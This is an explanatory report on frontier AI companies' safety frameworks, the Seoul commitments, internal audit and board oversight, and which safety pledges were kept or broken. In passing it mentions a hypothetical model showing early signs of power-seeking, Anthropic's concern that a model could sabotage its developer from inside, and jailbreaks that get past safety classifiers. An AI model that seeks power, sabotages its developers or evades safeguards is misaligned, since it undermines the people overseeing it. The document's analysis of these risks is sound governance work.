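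### OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their own

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would rate each model's risk, both with and without safeguards, as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

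Anthropic listed the safeguards a model needed, while OpenAI limited the risk that could remain once safeguards were in place. OpenAI could choose any sufficient measure, such as releasing a model only to trusted customers, but the rule then depended on the accuracy of the second rating, which measured the remaining risk. A forecast could also require a pause. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a better way of prompting and predict that a model still in training will reach the Critical risk level within six months. OpenAI then has to stop training it until safeguards are ready.

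Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. The framework defined seven "critical capability levels", one of which was enabling an amateur to carry out a severe cyberattack, and planned early-warning tests for each. It also described five grades of security and four grades of safeguards for models in use, but did not yet decide which grade each capability level would require.

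| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A warning test for the next safety level | A High or Critical rating, measured or forecast | An early-warning test for a capability level |
| What must follow | Pause training unless the next level's security is ready | No release above Medium and no further development above High, after safeguards | A response plan; if safeguards lag, a hold or "additional protocols" |
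| Who decides | No single decision-maker named | The chief executive or a delegate | Nobody named |
| Who can overrule | The board, by controlling changes to the text | The board | Nobody named |

OpenAI was the clearest about who was in charge. The company's leaders appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group and could make decisions without it. The board would automatically receive the paperwork and could reverse their decisions. OpenAI published these rules a month after its directors fired Altman and he returned. The board now had a written power to stop a release, but the staff could still threaten to leave if the board used it.

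Google DeepMind's "additional protocols" were an alternative to stopping. One example was a more precise test, which might show that a model was further from danger than the first test had suggested. This was a sensible option, and Anthropic had a similar one. But Anthropic needed its board's approval to replace a test and continue, whereas Google DeepMind did not disclose in its framework who would choose between running a better test and stopping.

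The frameworks also divided the risks differently. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary from the time, noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind graded each ability separately, while Anthropic's levels were based on a broader view of the model. Anthropic moved closer to the other two in its next version by tying specific safeguards to specific abilities.

### Sixteen companies sign in Seoul

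On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If mitigations could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". On paper, much of the industry had committed to pause, including companies that had never published a framework.

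The commitments were voluntary, however, and carried no penalty. Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and assessed the remaining risk itself. It could also change its approach if it explained the change publicly. So a company whose model was too dangerous could technically comply by holding the model back, or by raising the threshold and publishing its reasons. Breaking a promise announced by two governments might damage a company's reputation more than breaking a private one, but the damage would have to more than quadruple to change the invented company's decision.

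The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. Anyone could check whether a company had met this deadline, so it was the kind of observable promise that Schelling thought a reputation could support. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had kept its risks below its own thresholds.

### The case for promising early

Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper on if-then commitments and later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy. People disagree sharply about how soon AI will become dangerous, if it ever does, but Karnofsky argued in the paper that adopting if-then commitments "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". People only have to agree on what a company should do if a given situation arises.

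The invented company shows why this could work even for two executives who would probably never agree to pause today. The company would lose 22 if it had to keep the promise. An executive who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of that expects a loss of only 0.22, and can agree to the promise for the sake of good relations with legislators. A colleague who puts the chance at 1 in 2 expects a loss of 11, but may agree because a pause would spare other people harm of 100.

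But the sceptic's agreement may not last. Once a model reaches the threshold, the 0.22 becomes 22, and someone who never believed in the danger has a strong reason to dispute the test. An early agreement therefore needs a threshold clear enough to settle that dispute in advance.

The promise is also meant to make companies prepare. METR describes the halting conditions as applying "if the developer's mitigations are insufficient to manage the risks", so a company that has its safeguards ready in time need not stop. Suppose the invented company sees a one in four chance of reaching the threshold and is sure it would keep its promise. Ready safeguards would save it the 30 in profit that a pause would cost, so they are worth up to 7.5 in advance. If it expects to break the promise, the safeguards would save it only 5 in reputation and 8 in harm to itself, so they are worth up to 3.25. The company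 is therefore willing to spend more than twice as much on safety beforehand if its own managers believe it will keep the promise.

There is some evidence that this happened at Anthropic. In 2023 the company expected the ASL-3 requirements to apply within a year or two and to take substantial effort and investment. By 2024 it thought meeting the security standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) looks back on the policy and lists its effect as a "forcing function" among its successes. Anthropic was judging its own policy, but a company that didn't mean to keep its promise would have had less reason to put so many people on it.

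Finally, a company's practice can become a model for law. Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted its approach to be "exportable" and to offer lessons for regulators. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted the same structure in a proposal by prominent researchers, who wanted governments to decide in advance which policies to adopt if models gained certain abilities or caused certain harms. Legislators who copy a rule that companies already follow can at least answer the objection that compliance is impossible.

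### Exceptions for emergencies and for rivals

Anthropic's first policy set safety levels by measuring a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so the company could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The policy did allow for an exception in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in such a case, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its case to the public as far as possible. An ordinary business rival with weaker safeguards would hardly have met those conditions.

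The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and made the company's commitments depend much more on what rivals did. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's model would then add only a little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

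Anthropic no longer required that the rival be a bad actor or that AI be useful for defence, and it no longer had to consult governments before acting. The reasoning about marginal risk can be sound in a single case. If a rival's model has already exposed people to most of the danger, a pause might cost 30 and prevent little of it.

It works badly when several companies use it at once. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability does 100 units of harm to others, and a second adds only 20. If two companies each see that the other is about to release, each concludes that its own model will add just 20. Both go ahead, and the total harm is 120, whereas there would have been none if both had paused. Anthropic's clause covered rivals who were merely "on track" to pass a threshold, so a company with the same clause would not have had to wait for the other to go first.

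Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research organization GovAI, conclude that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They add that many people had understood the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. After dropping the commitment in February 2026, Anthropic described the earlier policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the footnote. The best defence of it is that the footnote was attached to the procedure for amending the policy, which required the board's approval, so the stricter safeguards would have applied until the board voted to lower them, whatever competitors did. But anyone relying on the promise needed to know that Anthropic had already described the circumstances in which it might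 change the policy.

The 2024 version also replaced several fixed numbers with judgment. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and the 1 percent rule, and tested for accumulated improvements every six months instead of every three. Self-copying no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. The company said that, to meet the three-month schedule, its teams had run frequent tests when they could have been designing better ones, and that detailed methods soon went out of date.

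The new rules were stricter in one respect. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it now had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it was to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

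The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the case for a model was good enough. If they chose to proceed, they had to inform the board and the trust first, but did not need their approval. An outsider would find it much harder to check whether the two executives had judged the case correctly than whether a model had passed three tasks out of five.

### Too vague, and no substitute for law

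Critics said from the start that the commitments were vague. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, pointed out that reasonable people would disagree about what counted as a "substantial" increase in risk. Safeguards are expensive, so a company could exploit this ambiguity to avoid them, against the spirit of its policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said how much risk it would accept, and the group thought both should be more cautious.

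Bloggers had similar complaints. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that the document existed but found it very vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

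*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) replied that companies should treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing an early version and improving it. Waiting for a mature science of testing could mean having no policy when the first dangerous model arrived. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) tried to make the thresholds more concrete by listing six abilities that might deserve commitments in advance. The Federation of American Scientists accepted part of Karnofsky's argument. It wanted numerical thresholds where possible, but recognized that the science was young and that companies might end up completing outdated checklists.

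Some of the vagueness in these commitments was reasonable, because in 2024 nobody knew how to measure exactly how much a model would help a novice build a weapon. A precise threshold without that knowledge might have been worse than a word like "substantially". But even without better tests, Google DeepMind could have named the person who would decide on a hold, and the Seoul signatories could have agreed on a consequence for breaking their commitments.

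The Federation's other main objection was that private promises cannot replace public policy. It compared AI to climate change, where the danger comes from everyone's combined emissions and no single company's restraint is enough. Governments can enforce a rule on every developer, including those that would never volunteer. The group also worried that companies that looked responsible would make legislation seem less urgent. There was a hint of this at the Seoul summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves".

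Still, the Federation thought the frameworks did more good than harm and wanted companies to keep writing them. Its fear that the frameworks would hold back legislation now looks too pessimistic. Williams and Freund point out that California, New York and the European Union later built on them in their own rules for frontier AI.

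## 2023 to 2025: Boards, auditors and risk officers as internal checks

Until those rules took effect, most of the people who could hold a company to its safety framework worked for it or sat on its board. Banks have long employed risk officers and auditors to catch colleagues who take too much risk. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, began arguing in 2022 that AI companies should do the same.

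Schuett (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause would cost a company so much that the people involved have "strong incentives to conclude that the safety measures are adequate". Researchers often test models they have built themselves, and someone who is keen to release a model may play down a worrying result without noticing. The company then never breaks its promise to pause, because it never concludes that a model has reached the threshold. Based on public information, Schuett thought that the leading developers had no board risk committee, chief risk officer or internal audit function.

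### Three lines of defence

Many companies, and nearly all banks, divide risk management among three groups called the three lines of defence. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line, usually the risk, legal and compliance teams, gives the first line expert help and challenges its judgment. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

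*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) described who would fill these roles at an AI company. The leader of each research project would be responsible for that project's risks, and one senior executive, such as the chief scientist, would be responsible for all of them. Schuett advised against splitting the executive's role, because shared responsibility is easily diluted. A chief risk officer would lead the second line. Schuett would mostly leave technical safety and ethics teams out of this line, since they rarely think of risk management as their job. Big technology companies already had internal auditors, who tended to neglect the risks that AI poses to society, while smaller labs would have to hire their first.

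The model's origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s. It became far more popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96 percent of financial institutions had adopted it.

Risk staff advise and auditors report, but management makes the decisions and only the board can overrule it. Risk staff and auditors therefore cannot stop a release unless the company gives them extra powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test under which a person is accountable only if some other body can see what they did, make them justify it, and impose consequences. At an AI company, the testers see the results but can't discipline anyone, and the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, may never see the results.

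### What each check can see and do

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who follow the company's risks more closely than the full board can. It guards against a chief executive weighing the danger of a release against its revenue without oversight. To do this, it needs the test results before the release, the right to question staff, and the power to reverse a decision or have the full board do so. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example.

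But outside directors work part time and learn most of what they know about the company from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief executive can capture a committee this way without replacing any of its members. Schuett cited Altman's firing as an example of how much such information gaps can matter, but conceded that it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have made a difference.

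A chief risk officer is the executive in charge of the risk management process. Having one prevents dangers from going unhandled because two teams each assume the other is handling them. The officer needs the raw test results, enough staff to examine them, and a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Critics cited by Schuett say that risk staff in banks were often too close to the people making the profits and came to share their appetite for risk. Some lacked the expertise to challenge those people, and others did not realize that they saw only what the business chose to show them.

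Internal audit guards against a risk officer who is wrong or has given in to pressure. The risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. At an AI company, auditors could ask why testers did not test a particular ability, or sit in on the meeting where staff decide what an ambiguous score means. They could also interview staff about whether the company follows its safety framework. Auditors need wide access and a board that approves their plan of work and protects them from the executives they examine.

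Senior managers can still find informal ways to influence auditors. They may not need to, since few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who doesn't understand a test can't dispute its result. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same shortage in discussing a hypothetical government project, which it suggests could have its own inspector general, the official who audits a US federal agency from within. It also reports a broad expert consensus in favour of internal audit at AI companies.

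*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what internal auditors might examine. Auditing the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, and the findings soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the company's governance, such as who can override a decision to hold a release, costs less, and the findings last longer. A company with no AI auditors could start by examining who makes decisions, which ordinary auditors already know how to do. For more technical work, the company's head of internal audit could hire outside specialists and limit what each of them sees.

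An outside audit helps when people inside a company have grown too close to one another. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent firms check whether companies follow their own frameworks. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Rivals are also more likely to believe an outsider, which matters because some companies judge acceptable risk by what their competitors have released.

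A company can weaken a voluntary review by limiting what the reviewer sees and what the public learns. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads policies and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not hold any release for the result. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts examine internal systems every year, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Deeper access also creates security risks. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that arose through third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

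All these checks fail if problems are never reported outside the team that discovers them. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A protected reporting channel lets the engineer go around the research lead, perhaps to internal audit, which can take the matter to the board without making sensitive details public. Anyone who uses the channel needs protection from retaliation, and another way to report complaints about the person who normally receives them.

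A company can have a good whistleblowing policy and still deter staff from speaking up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticize the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

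### One release, with and without the checks

Suppose the invented company from earlier has tested whether its new model can help people make biological weapons. The model stayed below the threshold on one test and exceeded it on another. The product team wants to release the model on Monday, and a competitor will launch a similar one later that week. The chief executive normally decides whether to release a model.

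An ambiguous result changes the calculation in favour of release. Say there is an even chance that the model is dangerous. The harm to itself that the company expects to avoid by pausing falls from 8 to 4. It also has little reputation to lose, because it can point to the reassuring test and deny that the model reached the threshold. Someone who feels a fraction w of the lost profit of 30 will now pause only if

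−30w + 4 > 0, or w < 0.13.

After a clear result, the limit was 0.43. An executive with a moderate stake in the company might therefore keep the promise after a clear warning but release the model after an ambiguous one. Tests of dangerous abilities are often ambiguous, so the people who interpret them need to be more independent of the profits than one would expect from the promise alone.

| Check | If the company lacks it | If the company has it |
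|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | The chief executive hears mainly from people who want to release | The officer can object and warn the board, but can stop the release only if it needs the officer's signature |
| Board risk committee | Only the chief executive or the full board can stop the release, and the board may not meet before Monday | The committee can stop it, if it has that power and learns of the doubt in time |
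| Internal audit | Directors rely on the executives' account of the tests | Auditors can tell directors that the account is wrong, but can't stop the release |
| Outside audit | Nobody independent has examined how the company tests | The reviewer can hold up the release only if the company agreed beforehand to wait for a clean report |
| Reporting channel | A worried tester can be silenced by a manager | The tester can reach the auditors or directors, but can't stop the release |

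The smallest combination likely to work is one body that can block a release and one source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. Without the committee, the company would still produce excellent warnings, but the chief executive could read them and release the model anyway. If the committee were the only check, directors could stop the release but might not learn of the second test until a newspaper reported it.

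It also matters whether a release can go ahead if the directors do nothing. It can at OpenAI, where the board can reverse a release but need not approve it, but not at Naver, where the board or its risk committee makes the decision. A product team that needs the directors' approval has more reason to get the results to them quickly than one that can release without it.

The directors can also order a better test before deciding whether to release the model or shelve it. Suppose the test would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would mean a loss of 3. For society, the expected loss is 54 from releasing at once (half of 108), 30 from pausing outright, and 18 from testing first (3, plus 30 half the time). The company's own expected loss is only 4 if it releases at once, but at least 9.5 if it tests first, because half the time it would discover a danger and then have to pause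 or knowingly break its promise. So the company is better off not finding out, and the most useful thing a risk officer or a committee can do may be to insist on the extra test.

### What happened in banks

Banks with these arrangements still had scandals. Schuett treats this as weak evidence against the three lines, since the banks may have set them up badly. That is fair, but it makes the model hard to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on poor execution. Schuett found no good study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, and considers its popularity only weak evidence in its favour.

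Researchers know somewhat more about internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. But auditors know what fraud looks like and have standards to check the accounts against, while there is no agreed standard for whether an AI company has "sufficiently" reduced the risk of a biological attack.

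Adding lines can also give people a false sense of security. If three groups each independently miss a danger 30 percent of the time, all three will miss it less than 3 percent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But if they all rely on the same test and it is wrong, all three will miss the danger, and the extra lines add nothing. AI companies are especially prone to this problem because they have few good tests for the most serious dangers. Each group may also relax because the others are watching. Schuett quotes the criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

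Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to a figure cited by Gomez and colleagues, so an auditor who visits once a year may be examining a model that the company has already replaced. Audits could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. Schuett considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, since rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

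This defence works better for releases than for emergencies. A company that discovers criminals misusing its model shouldn't have to wait for a committee before restricting access. Companies can avoid much of the problem by requiring several people to approve a release but letting any one of them suspend a model.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Staff who face a long list of required documents can complete every one without thinking about the danger, and a company may care more about having had an audit than about what the auditors found. For example, a company could advertise the minimal outside review without changing anything. Schuett proposes that auditors attend meetings and talk to people as well as read the paperwork, but this requires auditors who are willing to be unpopular.

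### SaferAI scores twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, examined how many of these checks twelve companies had written into their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each document against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0, if the company did not mention the practice, to 100, if its commitment was exemplary. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two more checked all 780 for consistency.

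The criteria covered identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, with each of these four areas worth a quarter of the total. Within governance, decision-making counted for 25 percent. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight by the board or a similar body counted for 20 percent each, culture for 10 percent and transparency for 5 percent.

Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. These are the totals, the governance scores and the results for the five checks, all in percent:

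| Company | Total | Governance | Board risk committee | Risk officer | Internal audit | Outside audit | Reporting culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 90 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 75 |
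| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 percent on board risk committees, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic was the only one with a well-described risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make risky decisions or challenge them. The officer decided on releases together with the chief executive, so the role seems to include both, which is awkward in a model that depends on keeping the two jobs apart. Anthropic also scored well for promising an outside review about once a year, though the review would cover only whether the company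 had followed its procedures.

A company that matched the best score among the twelve on every governance criterion would have reached 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent. This was the widest such gap of the four groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies haven't adopted the risk governance methods other industries developed long ago, whereas good methods for analysing some AI risks don't exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for weak governance than for vague thresholds.

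Another explanation is that some of the best scores came from companies with less to lose from strict commitments. G42, an Emirati company, earned 90 percent for its outside audits and its management risk committee, but it wasn't among the five companies that the study counted as leading in capability. A company far from the dangerous thresholds gives up little by promising strict checks. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

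The totals are a poor measure of any single check. Internal audit made up half of the audit score, which was 5 percent of the total, so if OpenAI had gone from no internal audit to a perfect one, its total would have risen by only 2.5 points. Rankings also depend heavily on what the raters count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

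Above all, SaferAI graded what companies had published, not what they did. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent on internal audit, although Schuett had noted in 2022 that its parent company, Alphabet, appeared to have an internal audit function. OpenAI scored 90 percent for its board committee because its document clearly describes the committee's powers, and it would have scored the same if the committee had never questioned a release. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that companies should publish these arrangements anyway, because outsiders can't hold companies to unpublished rules.

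In July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for their concern with safety had done poorly in an earlier round of SaferAI's scoring. The Future of Life Institute used broader evidence a year later. Its seven reviewers considered research, test results and a survey completed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

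The institute wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto. But a veto does little to constrain leaders who also choose the group's members, as OpenAI's did under its first framework. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers still couldn't even tell which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' consent, more than two years after its first framework.

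## 2024 to 2025: Which commitments were kept, missed or rewritten

SaferAI scored companies on their written commitments. Several of these commitments fell due in 2024 and 2025, so they can be compared with what the companies did.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would work out how to control AI systems far smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Most of that compute is specialized chips, and a chip used for safety research can't train the next product at the same time.

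The team never got close to 20 percent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets gave the team far less than promised, and that senior managers routinely rejected the researchers' requests for extra chips between budgets. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

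OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, giving the team 1 or 2 percent in its first year would have been consistent with the pledge. The words "to date" weakened the pledge further, because they tied it to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that computing power had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

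Any doubt ended in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said OpenAI would put more weight on testing the models it was building than on theories about future ones. That priority might justify moving chips elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why managers had been refusing requests while the pledge still stood.

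Most of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. One source, however, said the problem had existed from the start. A former employee later told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalizing people who worked on AGI safety.

OpenAI lost staff and reputation by breaking the pledge. At least six other safety researchers left in the months around the two resignations, though not all of them because of chips. The pledge had the same weakness as the invented company's promise to pause. OpenAI gained any goodwill from it in July 2023, but keeping the pledge meant giving up chips every quarter after that.

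OpenAI's exit agreements also made bad publicity less likely by allowing the company to take back the vested shares of departing employees who criticized it. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known of the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that in 2026 OpenAI did accept a 20 percent computing overhead for safety, this time to monitor its models.

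### Hurried tests and a late safety report

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to test new models thoroughly, and its first Preparedness Framework required a risk rating before release. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was an early test of both commitments. According to the Sun Journal, three people told reporters that safety team members felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

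OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. It rated the model's risk as Medium, which its framework allowed it to release, so it formally complied. The complaint was that testers had too little time to know whether the rating was right. The framework set no minimum length for the tests, and outsiders could see that OpenAI had run them but not how well. By April 2025 the Financial Times was reporting that safety testing at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* repeated the claim.

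Google's lapse was easier to check. It had also promised the White House that it would publish reports on important new models, including safety test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Obsolete called the document light on details. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available. But people were already using the model, and if a company can postpone a report by calling a release experimental, the promise sets no real deadline. Google got some bad press, and that August sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments.

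### Who missed the Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen had published one, according to METR. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the four companies that signed later, only Magic and NVIDIA had frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready in February and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

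The agreement had no penalty, and a company whose models attract little scrutiny won't lose much reputation by ignoring it. Anyone can check whether a company met the deadline, but that puts little pressure on the company if hardly anyone does. Expense probably wasn't what stopped these six companies, since a framework doesn't cost much to write. They also had less to fear from one than most, because none of them was leading the field.

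### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy committed it to applying ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below that threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released it on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards in place, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

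If the safeguards had not been ready and interim measures had been inadequate, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Claude Opus 4 or delete its weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also required the company to pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place, so missing that standard could have delayed later models too.

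Some safeguards applied to people using the model. Anthropic trained separate AI models, called classifiers, to read requests and answers as they were produced and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks and let vetted customers apply for exemptions from the classifiers.

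Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights from theft. An employee who needed access to the weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught. About 5.2 percent of employees worked on security, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the policy had predicted.

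One reading is that Anthropic kept an expensive promise. It paid for the safeguards before it knew that the model needed them, and they still cost money each time someone uses the model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the classifiers at close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. They also block some harmless requests. In 2026, Anthropic said that having to comply had led it to develop better classifiers. If so, the threat of a pause worked as its supporters had hoped, by pushing Anthropic to prepare in time to avoid one.

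The less flattering reading starts with a footnote in the policy that Anthropic changed on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, the security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people with continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from an employee with that access who tried to steal them acting alone.

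Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in a change log, which also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it worried that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. The other ability that triggered ASL-3 security was automating research. Anthropic's main worry there was that a model would sabotage its own developer from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

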